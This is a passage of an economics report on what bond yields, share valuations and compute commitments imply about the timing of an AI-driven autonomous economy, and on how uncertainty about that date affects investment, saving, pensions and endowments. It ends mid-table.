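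Real investors are uncertain about the jump in growth, which weakens the signal in bond yields. If they gave the jump in year 20 a 50 percent chance and otherwise expected growth to stay at 2 percent, the 30-year bond would yield about 4.1 percent. At a 20 percent chance, it would yield only 3.4 percent. The yield stays closer to 3 percent than a simple average would suggest because people value an extra dollar more in the future in which they are poorer.

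### What current yields leave room for

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that 30-year inflation-protected U.S. government bonds yielded 2.7 percent in May 2026. This is slightly below the 3 percent in the example for an economy in which growth never jumps.

The comparison is less damaging to early dates than it looks, because the formula tends to predict yields that are too high. When Chow and colleagues first published their argument as a forum post in January 2023, their model predicted a yield of 2.8 percent without AI, while the actual yield was 1.6 percent. The increase that AI should cause is therefore more informative than the level. They calculated it for several beliefs about when AI would arrive, assuming that it would raise growth to 30 percent a year with a probability of 85 percent and otherwise cause extinction:

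| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The 30-year yield rose by 1.1 percentage points between the end of 2022 and May 2026. If AI caused the whole increase, and investors had previously ignored AI, they would now be giving transformative AI about a 20 percent chance by 2043. But if they expected AI to raise growth to only 10 percent, with no risk of extinction, the same increase would be consistent with roughly even odds of a jump in growth in 2046. The increase could therefore reflect either a small chance of an enormous change or a larger chance of a more modest one.

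The yield also depends on how fast people's spending grows, regardless of whether people or machines do the work. An autonomous economy that grew by 3 percent a year, as Restrepo's model allows, would hardly affect interest rates. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect rapid AI progress to add one percentage point to growth in the late 2040s. With σ at 1, that would add only one point to interest rates in those years. If bond investors agreed with these economists, yields would be almost the same whether or not investors expected AI to surpass people at most tasks by 2030.

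Fast growth might leave interest rates low if it brought new things to buy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Someone who expects doctors to offer an expensive treatment for aging in 2050 has reason to save for it, however rich she expects to be. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. A strong desire to keep up with the neighbors could also break it, because people who grow rich together would feel no better off. A risk of extinction would still raise rates in either case.

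In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real yields have tended to come before faster growth. This evidence covers only ordinary growth rates, because the data on inflation-protected bonds go back to 1985 at the earliest, and none of these countries has since grown at anything like 30 percent a year.

In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

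### How bonds have reacted to new AI models

Yields on long-term U.S. government bonds have tended to fall around major AI model releases, though good news about AI should push them up if the formula captures how investors think. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) first studied major releases in 2023 and 2024, and a July 2026 revision extends the study to 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Around these dates, yields typically fell by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) and stayed lower for about six weeks.

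Andrews and Farboodi compared these movements with those around thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates. Over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, the declines were larger than chance would explain. Over 30 days on either side, the evidence was no longer clear after they adjusted for the number of bonds they had tested.

They also used Metaculus forecasts to judge whether each release pointed to faster or slower AI progress. Forecasters' median date for general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier.

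*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) uses a much shorter window, from the day before a release to the day after. It examines four estimates of the real interest rate that investors expect in the long run, excluding the extra return they demand for the risk of holding long-term bonds. Across 26 release dates, these estimates fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points.

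However, the same estimates rose by an average of 116 basis points from their lows in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle. Their result makes it hard to attribute the higher yields since 2022 to AI, unless investors learned about AI mostly between releases. The two studies use mostly the same release dates, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

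Another reason for caution is that Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response to the releases in the S&P 500 or in the shares of Nvidia, whose chips several leading AI companies use. If a release changed investors' view of the whole economy, it should presumably have changed their view of Nvidia.

The effect may also depend on which models are included. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about ten basis points around the median closed release and rose by about as much around the median open release. With the two groups combined, the effect was close to zero. The rise around open releases was harder to distinguish from the general trend, but the difference between the groups was fairly robust.

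### Why good news about AI might lower yields

One explanation is that investors may have expected each new AI model to be better than it was, and so lowered their forecasts of growth. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release would have cut expected growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases that adds up to 1.5 points, which is implausibly large for an economy that normally grows by about 2 percent a year. Disappointment also fits poorly with the finding that yields fell most when Metaculus forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier, although bond investors may have started out more optimistic than those forecasters.

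In the model, the declines could also mean that investors came to see extreme outcomes such as extinction or unlimited abundance as less likely. To explain all the declines, investors' estimate of the yearly chance of such an outcome would have had to fall by about 2.9 percentage points. They must then have started with an estimate of at least 2.9 percent a year, or about 45 percent over 20 years. Few bond investors can have believed the chance was that high in 2022.

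Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), suggest instead that AI makes government debt safer. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises almost automatically, but most spending doesn't. Figures from the Congressional Budget Office imply that when slower growth reduces revenue by a dollar, mandatory spending falls by only about eight cents. Kung and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of U.S. government debt by $1.3 trillion. Nominal yields would fall by about 70 basis points if investors fully took this into account. At that rate, about 0.01 percentage points of extra growth would explain a fall of nine basis points.

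This explanation is easy to believe because it requires so little extra growth, but two findings are evidence against it being the main cause. The price of insurance against a U.S. government default hardly moved around the releases. Christensen and Rudebusch also found that the expected real rate itself fell, after they removed much of the compensation for risk that safer public finances would reduce. Kung and colleagues point out that Congress might spend the windfall on tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

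A third explanation concerns who receives the gains, and it matters most for an autonomous economy. Maresca's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) drops the assumption that everyone gets richer together. In its model, AI that can do most human work raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent.

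Suppose a nurse expects AI to halve her income over 20 years, a fall of about 3.5 percent a year. With impatience of 1 percent and σ at 1, she would lend at a real rate as low as −2.5 percent, because she will need the money more later than she does now. A robot company owner who expects to grow 10 percent richer every year would borrow at any rate below 11 percent. The interest rate depends on which of them has more influence on the price of safe bonds. If owners keep most of their wealth in shares and can't or won't borrow much, people like the nurse could keep the rate very low even in a booming economy.

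Chow and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that wealthy investors have more influence on asset prices, and that AI could not produce 30 percent growth without benefiting nearly everyone. The first reply is strong, since the robot owner can move far more money than the nurse. The second is weaker, because in some models of full automation, capital eventually receives nearly all income. Wealthy people also tend to save more of what they earn, so even they might use their gains to buy safe bonds and push yields down.

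Björkegren's result fits this explanation fairly well. Profits from a closed model go mainly to the company that owns it, while any firm can use an open model cheaply. Investors might therefore expect closed models to concentrate wealth more than open ones do. But Björkegren lists this as only one of several possibilities, and the evidence comes from a small number of releases.

Theory doesn't settle the direction of interest rates either. In an earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca modeled households that compete to build up wealth before AI arrives. One-year interest rates in the model rose to 10–16 percent. Blockworks quotes Maresca as saying the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, the bond manager PIMCO says AI could lower real rates over the medium term even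 if it eventually raises growth.

### What share prices add

Share prices are an unclear guide to the date, even though owners of companies would gain most from an economy run by machines. The prospect of faster growth raises the dividends investors expect, which pushes share prices up, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount those dividends, which pushes prices down.

If dividends grow at a constant rate forever and investors ignore risk, a share's price is the coming year's dividend divided by the interest rate minus the growth rate. In the earlier example, with σ at 1, the interest rate is 3 percent when growth is 2 percent, and 11 percent when growth is 10 percent. The gap is one percentage point in both cases, so the share is worth 100 times its dividend whether or not the economy booms. If σ is 0.5, faster growth would lower the price from 33 times the dividend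 to 9 times. A risk of extinction would also lower it. High share prices therefore can't by themselves show that investors expect an AI boom.

Wachter and Wachter work backward from actual prices. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500 were 1.06 percent of share prices. Adding 5 percentage points for risk to the 2.7 percent bond yield gives a required real return of about 8 percent. Dividends provide about 1 percent, so growth has to provide the other 7 percent every year.

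Dividend growth of 7 percent a year is far above any growth rate the economy as a whole has sustained. Over 50 years, dividends growing at that rate would increase 29-fold, while an economy growing by 2 percent a year would less than triple. If the assumptions are right, either investors expect much faster economic growth or a large shift of income toward shareholders, or shares are overpriced.

These assumptions may well be wrong. If investors accept 3 points of compensation for risk instead of 5, the required growth falls below 5 percent. Companies also buy back their own shares. If they bought back 2 percent each year, dividends per share would grow 2 points faster than total dividends, so the required growth in total dividends would be 2 points lower. The estimate also covers all 500 companies, including banks and supermarkets, so it doesn't measure what investors expect from AI companies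 alone.

Profits can also grow without an economic boom. If profits rose from 12 to 24 percent of national income over 20 years, they would grow about 3.5 percentage points a year faster than the economy. Shareholders would do very well even if AI added nothing to output and only replaced wages with profit. High valuations are therefore consistent with either explosive growth or a shift of income from wages to profits in an economy that grows at its usual pace.

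Wachter and Wachter derive a rough date from valuations. They infer from how much large technology companies are investing that a major AI advance multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. To justify dividend growth of 7 percent, such an advance would need about a 4 percent chance of happening each year after 2030. At that rate, the chance of at least one more advance reaches 50 percent in about 2047. But this calculation applies a growth rate for the whole share market to the AI sector, and an advance of that size would still leave many jobs to people.

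In the same model, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about 3 points. AI makes the future richer on average but also much more uncertain, and people save more when they are uncertain. This is another reason low bond yields could coexist with high hopes for AI. Andrews and Farboodi found that changes in uncertainty explained little of what happened around AI model releases, but uncertainty could still have been high throughout.

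### How much of a date prices contain

Chow and colleagues' best argument for trusting the bond market is that anyone who knew it was wrong could make a fortune. If long-term real yields rose by 3 points, a fund of inflation-protected bonds with an average life of around 20 years would lose roughly 60 percent of its value, and investors who had bet against it would profit. In January 2023 they estimated that at least $1 trillion was at stake in U.S. government bonds alone.

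This argument is stronger for 2030 than for 2050. The bet makes money only when other investors change their minds, and a fund manager whose clients review results every year can't wait two decades for that. If Maresca's 2026 model is right, yields would fall, so the bet could lose money even if AI arrives on schedule.

The less likely an investor thinks low yields would be before an early boom, the more they should therefore reduce her estimate that one is coming. Suppose she starts with a 20 percent chance of explosive growth by 2036, and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that yields would be as low as they are now if no such boom were coming. If she expects other investors to notice a coming boom, she might put the chance of yields this low before a boom at only 30 percent, and her estimate should fall to about 8 percent. If she thinks other investors would probably miss it, or that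 the gains would go to a few owners, she might put that chance at 80 percent, and her estimate should fall only to about 18 percent.

Neither calculation helps an investor choose between 2060 and 2100 as the date when machines will do most of the work. Thirty-year bonds mature too early, and even a much longer bond would provide little evidence about an autonomous economy that grows at an ordinary pace.

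## How an uncertain date changes what an investment is worth

An investor who plans around a single date for the autonomous economy can misjudge an investment's value by a factor of six. Suppose an asset will pay 100 once machines do most of the world's work. If that is certain to happen in 2100, the asset is worth about 2.5 today at a discount rate of 5 percent. If 2100 is only the median of a wide spread of dates, the asset can be worth about 16, mostly because of the small chance that it pays soon. Uncertainty also gives firms a reason to delay spending they can't undo, and gives workers a reason to own shares that would rise if their wages fell.

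### Why the median is the wrong date to use

With continuous discounting at a rate *r*, a payment of 100 in *t* years has a present value of 100 × e^(−rt). For 74 years at 5 percent, that comes to 2.5.

Now suppose the date is random with a constant hazard rate *h*, meaning that the event has the same chance of happening each year if it hasn't happened yet. A median of 74 years implies a hazard rate of ln 2 ÷ 74, or about 0.94 percent a year. Averaging the present value over all possible dates gives:

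value = 100 × h / (h + r) = 100 × 0.94 / 5.94 ≈ 15.8

The event has only a 17 percent chance of happening within 20 years, but those years account for about 70 percent of the investment's value. Dates after 2100 account for half of the probability but about 1 percent of the value.

The effect depends on how far away the median is:

| Median date | Value if the date is certain | Value if the date is random |
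|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 70 | 66 |
| 2040 | 50 | 50 |
| 2060 | 18 | 29 |
| 2100 | 2.5 | 15.8 |

Uncertainty about the date makes the asset more valuable when the median date is distant, because the actual date could turn out to be much earlier. It makes the asset slightly less valuable when the median is only a few years away, because the actual date could turn out to be much later.

The hazard rate doesn't have to be constant. The invented forecaster from the start of the report gave adoption a 50 percent chance by 2060 and a 30 percent chance of never happening. If the probability is spread evenly between the years in her table, the asset is worth about 30 to her, and almost three-quarters of that comes from the chance of adoption before 2040. If she changed "never" to "just after 2100", the value would rise by less than 1. Two investors can disagree about whether full autonomy will ever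 arrive and still agree on a price, as long as they agree about the next few decades.

Mechigian says that an end-of-century thesis does not, on its own, justify investing today. That is right if the date is certain, but a 17 percent chance of arrival within 20 years would be enough to make it wrong.

### When an early date doesn't help the investor

The figure of 15.8 assumes that the asset still exists when the event happens, that its owner collects the whole payoff, and that the event could happen as easily next year as in 2090. Relaxing these assumptions lowers the value quickly:

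| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate, median of 2100 | 15.8 |
| The asset also has a 5% chance of failing each year | 8.6 |
| Only one of ten similar companies collects the payoff | 1.6 |
| The event can't happen for 20 years, with the same median | 7.5 |
| The event can't happen for 40 years, with the same median | 3.9 |
| 5% yearly failure, one winner in ten, and nothing for 20 years | 0.15 |

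A yearly chance that an investment fails works like a higher discount rate. The failure could be a bankruptcy, an expired patent or a government seizure of the asset. An investor can deal with the risk from rivals by owning ten competing companies, provided that the winner is among them and its shares are for sale.

The delay matters most for physical work, where the shortage of robots keeps the hazard rate close to zero for some years. A constant hazard rate is more reasonable for office work. An investor who uses the same hazard rate to value a robot maker and a bookkeeping program will probably pay too much for the robot maker.

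### The option to wait

An uncertain date also affects when to invest. Suppose a logistics company can build a robotic warehouse for 100, either this year or next. By next year it will know whether robots can handle mixed goods reliably. There is a 30 percent chance that they can, in which case the warehouse will be worth 330. Otherwise it will be worth 22 as ordinary storage. Both values are in next year's money, and the company discounts at 10 percent a year.

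If the company builds now, the warehouse will be worth 114.4 next year on average, or 104 discounted to today, so the company gains 4 after paying 100. If it waits, it will build only if the robots work. Waiting is therefore worth 0.3 × (330 − 100) ÷ 1.1, or about 63. This is much better than building now because the company avoids a 70 percent chance of spending 100 on a warehouse worth 22.

Economists call this right to invest later, without a duty to do so, a real option. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains that investing uses up the option, so its value is part of the cost. The warehouse therefore costs 100 plus the 63 the company could have had by waiting, which is far more than 104. The usual business-school rule, to invest whenever the present value exceeds the price, ignores this cost. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to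 Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

Some firms seem to invest as option value theory predicts. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* found that the theory explained both the timing and the size of capacity investments at Canadian copper mines. But copper prices are easier to observe than progress toward an autonomous economy, so someone investing in AI may wait a year and learn little.

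Waiting costs more when the investment would earn money from the start. In Pindyck's example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and from next year the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At a 10 percent discount rate, building now is worth $300 and waiting a year is worth $386. But if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build now, because the income lost by waiting a year would exceed the value of what it could learn. An accounting practice whose new software already saves more than it costs has little reason to wait for the next version.

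### Do early movers win?

In the warehouse example, waiting remains better unless the delay cuts the good outcome from 330 to below about 115, a fall of almost two-thirds. Supporters of early investment often argue that latecomers will find the market taken, but a rival would need a 94 percent chance of shutting the company out completely before investing now became the better choice. A complete shutout can happen when a market has room for only one firm, which is Pindyck's example of a case where a firm can't wait. It is less likely in warehousing or bookkeeping, where customers can switch suppliers.

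The argument for moving early gets stronger as success becomes more likely. If the robots had a 60 percent chance of working, building now would be worth 88 and waiting about 125. A delay that cut the good outcome by only a fifth, to about 261, would then justify building now. An investor who expects the autonomous economy soon therefore has more reason to move early, both because the payoff is closer and because waiting is less likely to reveal bad news.

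A company can also run a small pilot instead of deploying AI now or waiting. Tewari (2026) models this choice in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* and finds that the pilot beats waiting when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. Suppose the logistics company would lose some customers by waiting, which would lower the good outcome to 250 and make the option worth 41. If a pilot costing 10 kept the good outcome at 330, the option would be worth 53 after subtracting the pilot's cost.

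Tewari also shows that faster AI progress can be a reason to delay investing. Suppose next year's improvement in AI is worth $100,000 to a firm that installs its system next year, but only $25,000 to a firm that installed one this year and can't easily upgrade it. The more improvement the firm expects, the stronger its reason to wait. That reason largely disappears if the system is easy to upgrade. Tewari, who works at a venture firm, tests the argument with numerical examples rather than company data, so it is unclear how often firms are in this position. *GATE* describes a similar effect across the whole economy, where uncertainty about how much computing automation requires can reduce investment in AI.

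The option to wait is worth much less to someone buying listed shares. The logistics company can still build for 100 after the good news, but if the warehouse were a listed company, its shares would already have risen to 330. For example, a private funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). When its shares began trading in November, the price briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Part of the difference was new money from investors, but most of it was a higher price for the same business. Listed shares are also easy to sell, so buying them isn't irreversible. Investing in a private fund that investors can't leave for ten years is much more like building the warehouse.

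### AI shares as insurance for wages

An investment can be worth buying even if its average return is poor, as long as it pays when the buyer most needs money. A translator who earns $60,000, for example, might see a 10 percent chance that AI will cut her income to $15,000. An asset that pays $1 if that happens and nothing otherwise would pay ten cents on average. Economists often assume that an extra dollar matters four times as much to someone with a quarter of the income. On that assumption, she should be willing to pay about 40 cents for the first dollar of protection. A chip investor whose income would double in the same event should be willing to pay only about five cents.

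*Hedging the Singularity* applies this idea to the stock market. In the model by Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the share that goes to a typical household. The household's consumption falls by a quarter. AI companies' dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20 percent. Households therefore want AI shares as protection and bid up their price:

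| Yearly chance of the event | Chance it causes extinction | AI share price ÷ dividend | Other share price ÷ dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

At a yearly chance of 1 percent, AI shares cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. High prices for AI shares could therefore reflect fear of losing wages as well as optimism about profits. The risk of extinction reduces the price difference, because AI shares can't insure investors against lost wages if everyone is dead.

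The model's price levels are unrealistic (in May 2026 the S&P 500 traded at about 94 times its dividends), so the comparison between the two kinds of shares is more useful than the figures themselves. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen warns that its proposition about households wanting to block AI development is wrong as written.

Chen raises the more practical problem that ordinary savers can't buy much of what they need. Founders and early investors hold large stakes in private AI companies, and some of the companies that will displace workers don't exist yet. If households could buy shares in all these companies, the extra demand for listed AI shares would largely disappear.

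Savers have gained some access since Chen revised the paper in July. Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the shares in its public offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), and index funds and workplace pension plans could soon hold the shares too (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*). OpenAI remains private and has moved its offering to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). But savers who buy now pay a price that already includes years of expected growth, and they cannot yet buy shares in a company that will be founded in 2035.

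The insurance can also fail when workers need it. If falling wages reduce spending, AI companies' shares may fall too. Competition could also pass most of the gains to users as lower prices. An engineer at an AI company who puts her savings into AI shares takes on more risk, since a collapse of the industry would take both her job and her savings.

Corporate bonds offer even less protection. Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* that firms whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI had rising share values after ChatGPT's release but also had to pay more to borrow. They interpret this as the effect of a real option to reorganize the workforce. If the reorganization succeeds, shareholders keep the gain and lenders get only what they are owed, but if it fails, lenders may lose money too.

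### What a household should save

Early AI could make saving pointless, if it brings abundance for everyone, or essential, if wages collapse while owners grow rich.

A 40-year-old has no savings and no state pension, and wants to spend the same amount every year until she is 90. If her savings earn 3 percent a year after inflation and she works until 67, she must save 29 percent of her pay. If her wages stop in ten years, she must save 67 percent. Even if returns rise to 10 percent once her wages stop, she must save 46 percent. Few people could save that much, so most households can't protect themselves from an early loss of wages by saving alone.

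If an investor thinks she has only a 20 percent chance of losing her wages early, saving somewhat more than she otherwise would is a sensible compromise. She can spend the extra money later if she doesn't need it, but she can't easily replace money she spent because she expected AI to make everyone rich.

An investor could be saving partly to compete with other savers. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* models an economy in which AI takes over all human labor at an uncertain date, and households then control AI workers in proportion to their wealth. A household that is 10 percent richer gets 10 percent more of them. Everyone therefore saves more, but nobody gets ahead, because the total amount of labor is fixed. That assumption makes saving look more futile than it probably is, since real savings could pay for more robots and data centers. The incentive to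 compete disappears if a government gives everyone an equal share of the AI workers.

Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected workers' share of income to fall to 50 percent by 2050, or 45 percent if AI progresses rapidly. In Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, Larry Swedroe draws the milder conclusion that people should own shares and other productive assets and not rely on wages alone. But the same economists expected the median household's real income to rise in every scenario, so their forecast gives most households a reason to own some capital but not to prepare for a life without wages.

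### Pension funds and endowments

A pension fund that has promised fixed payments needs to worry less about when an autonomous economy arrives than about whether its bonds match those payments. Suppose it has promised $100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years. At a real yield of 2.7 percent, that promise is worth $45 today. If the fund holds $45 of ten-year bonds and yields fall to zero, the promise is worth $100 but the bonds only $59. If yields rise to 5.7 percent, the fund has a surplus of about $15. With 30-year bonds, the value of the bonds and the promise would rise and fall together.

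Economists disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates, so a pension fund is safer matching its bonds to the pensions it has promised than betting on either direction. The fund can't count on much warning from the bond market, since Maresca's later paper finds only a muted effect on yields at every maturity (Marginal Revolution reprinted the abstract). If the fund relies on contributions from current workers, an employer that replaces its staff will stop paying in while pensioners still have to be paid.

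How fast an endowment should spend depends on what the money is for. Suppose a charity treats a disease, earns 5 percent a year on its investments, and thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of curing the disease each year. A dollar it keeps for a year will on average do only 1.05 × 0.9, or about 95 cents' worth of good, so the charity should spend faster. If the yearly chance is 0.94 percent, which puts the median date of a cure at about 2100, the dollar will do $1.04 worth of good, which favors waiting. A university that expects to need money whatever AI does has no such reason to spend faster.

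### Uncertain interest rates and the distant future

Endowments also have to value payoffs a century away without knowing future interest rates. Weitzman (1998) argues in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* that they should average the present values that different rates produce, not the rates themselves.

*Harnessing uncertainty*, from Shaping Tomorrow's World, gives an example from Kenneth Arrow and colleagues. A payment of $1,000 in 50 years is worth $606.53 today at a discount rate of 1 percent and $30.20 at 7 percent. If both rates are equally likely, the average value is about $318, which is equivalent to discounting at a single rate of 2.3 percent. Discounting at the average rate of 4 percent would give only $135. The equivalent single rate falls to 1.7 percent over 100 years and approaches 1 percent over longer periods, because the payment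 eventually becomes almost worthless at 7 percent and nearly all of the average comes from the 1 percent case.

By the same reasoning, uncertainty about the discount rate raises the value of 100 paid for certain in 2100. If the rate is equally likely to be 3 or 7 percent, the payment is worth 5.7, compared with 2.5 at a fixed 5 percent. When the payment date is also random, uncertainty about the rate raises the value only from 15.8 to 17.8, because most of the value comes from early dates, when the rate has had less time to affect it.

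But Weitzman assumes that the payoff doesn't depend on how the rest of the economy turns out. That is reasonable for a forest that will store carbon in any case, but doubtful for a robot company, which may pay off mainly in a booming economy with high interest rates. The low-rate case would then add little to the company's value, because the company would pay investors little in that case. An investor therefore shouldn't use Weitzman's result to justify a high price for shares in an autonomous economy.

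Gollier (2009) also objects on theoretical grounds that Weitzman arbitrarily assumes people should accept any project with a positive expected present value. In a model with people who dislike risk, Gollier finds that the direction of Weitzman's result can still be right, but only under certain conditions. One condition, already clear from Weitzman's paper, is that low interest rates last. If rates always returned quickly to the same average, uncertainty about them would matter much less.

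### Owning capital after full automation

Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that people who own no capital when machines take over the last human jobs may never catch up, though the paper makes no claim about when that will happen. Today a poor person can earn wages, save and buy shares. Building more machines also tends to raise wages, since each machine needs people to run it. Full automation would remove both ways of catching up. They expect almost everything to end up with the people who were richest at the transition, or with whichever of their heirs save the most and invest for the long run.

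Many households would start that race at a disadvantage. About 25 percent of Americans have no wealth at all, and 42 percent owned no shares in 2022. The poorest half of Americans have about half of their wealth in real estate, usually their own homes, and an ordinary house does not help produce chips or robots. The fastest-growing companies are also often private, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today.

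Trammell and Patel advise people who want a large share of future wealth to accumulate capital early, join or invest in private AI firms, and take unusual risks, although these people "will probably go bust". This advice is for someone who cares about her rank among the rich, and it would be reckless for a household that mainly wants to pay its bills.

They recommend that people who are already rich follow something close to the Kelly rule, which sets the size of each bet to make wealth grow as fast as possible over the long run. If a bet doubles the stake 60 percent of the time and loses it otherwise, the rule is to stake a fifth of one's wealth. Someone who staked everything on each of ten such bets in a row would have a 99.4 percent chance of losing it all.

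Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that workers' share of income falls to zero only if machines can perfectly replace people in every job, or if the return on new machines stays high forever, however many there are. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes existing machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want 3 percent a year for waiting, a new machine must return more than 33 percent a year before anyone will build it. Albrecht thinks capital's share of income could instead level off at 60, 70 or 80 percent.

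Albrecht also disputes the proposal to limit inequality with a global tax on capital. International agreement would stop capital from moving abroad, but people could still respond to the tax by saving less. Fewer machines would then be built, leaving workers with less equipment and lower wages.

The reply is a strong argument against the prediction that workers will receive nothing. Obsolescence is a real cost for chips, though a smaller one for power stations and land. The reply is a weaker argument against owning capital, since capital that earned 70 percent of all income would still be well worth having. The main difference for a household is that someone who owns nothing in 2040 can still save and buy shares if workers keep 30 percent of a much larger income, but not if they keep almost nothing.

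Both sides assume that investors will still own their assets after the transition. A war, a confiscatory tax or a new government could end that ownership, so the yearly chance of failure that an investor uses to value an asset should include these risks.

### Which decisions depend on the date

Some rules make sense for almost any date:

- Value an investment over the whole spread of possible dates, and check how much of the value comes from the next 20 years.
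- Before making an irreversible investment, work out how much a year's delay would cost. If a small trial would teach enough to justify its cost, run the trial first.
- Own a broad range of companies as well as relying on wages, because nobody knows which companies will win.
- Keep enough safe savings, and little enough debt, to get by if the autonomous economy arrives late or never.
- Match fixed promises with bonds that mature at the same time.

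Other decisions depend heavily on when machines will do most of the work:

| Decision | By about 2035 | After about 2070 | If both are plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much a worker saves | As much as she can while wages last | Enough for an ordinary retirement | Somewhat more than for an ordinary retirement |
| Seven years of training for a new career | May never repay its cost | Can pay off for decades | Start with skills that pay off within a few years |
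| Ten-year investment in a robot maker | Could pay off before the fund closes | Likely to end too early | Limit it to money she can afford to lose |
| Charity working on a problem AI may solve | Spend faster | Spread the spending out | Spend somewhat faster and review every year |

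## How investors are committing capital now

The largest investments in AI will pay off only if AI earns trillions of dollars a year by the early 2030s, but they don't depend on machines running the economy by then. A handful of technology companies are spending most of the money, and they have committed much of it years before they will know how much AI their customers want. A delay of one or two years can bankrupt a company with fixed payments to make, even though it hardly matters in a forecast for 2060.

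### What companies have promised to spend

Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of future spending commitments at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle in October, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion is for leases that haven't started. Alphabet alone has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The total is rough, because each company reports its commitments differently and some of the money isn't for data centers. *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (Axios, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley separately counted about $3 trillion at seven companies, on top of $770 billion of debts and leases already on their balance sheets.

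Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of commitments in a securities filing on November 2 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Eight days later, it raised the figure to $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). This can't simply be added to the $3 trillion, because Anthropic owes at least $276.2 billion of it to Google, Amazon and Microsoft (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*), which are building data centers partly to serve Anthropic. If Anthropic couldn't pay, those companies would lose some of the revenue they expect from the data centers.

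Some of these commitments are firmer than others. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion is in contracts that Anthropic or a supplier may be able to end, for example if the supplier can't raise the money to build. Anthropic must make its minimum payments to Google and Amazon whether or not it uses the capacity, but only once the capacity is ready. Its payments are therefore delayed if a data center is finished late, but not if customer demand grows more slowly than expected.

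The payments are concentrated in the next four years. Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Payments would average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, then about $30 billion a year from 2031 to 2045. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, so it must grow by about 70 percent to match the $117 billion, before salaries and other costs. It grew by 47 percent in that quarter alone. The contracts therefore require rapid growth to continue for a while, but they do not require the economy to be transformed.

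Shareholders are counting on much more. PitchBook (2026) calculates that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May required 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion. That means growth of roughly 50 to 65 percent a year from the third-quarter level. The market has since valued the company at about twice as much.

*AI’s race to transform the world before the money runs out* (Eisenhammer, 2026) reports an estimate by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School that revenue across the American AI industry must reach about $3.55 trillion a year by 2032 for investors to earn 10 percent. JPMorgan estimates that Nvidia's share price makes sense only if American productivity grows by 3 to 5 percent a year for the next decade, compared with an official forecast of 1.75 percent.

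| Commitment | What it needs | By when |
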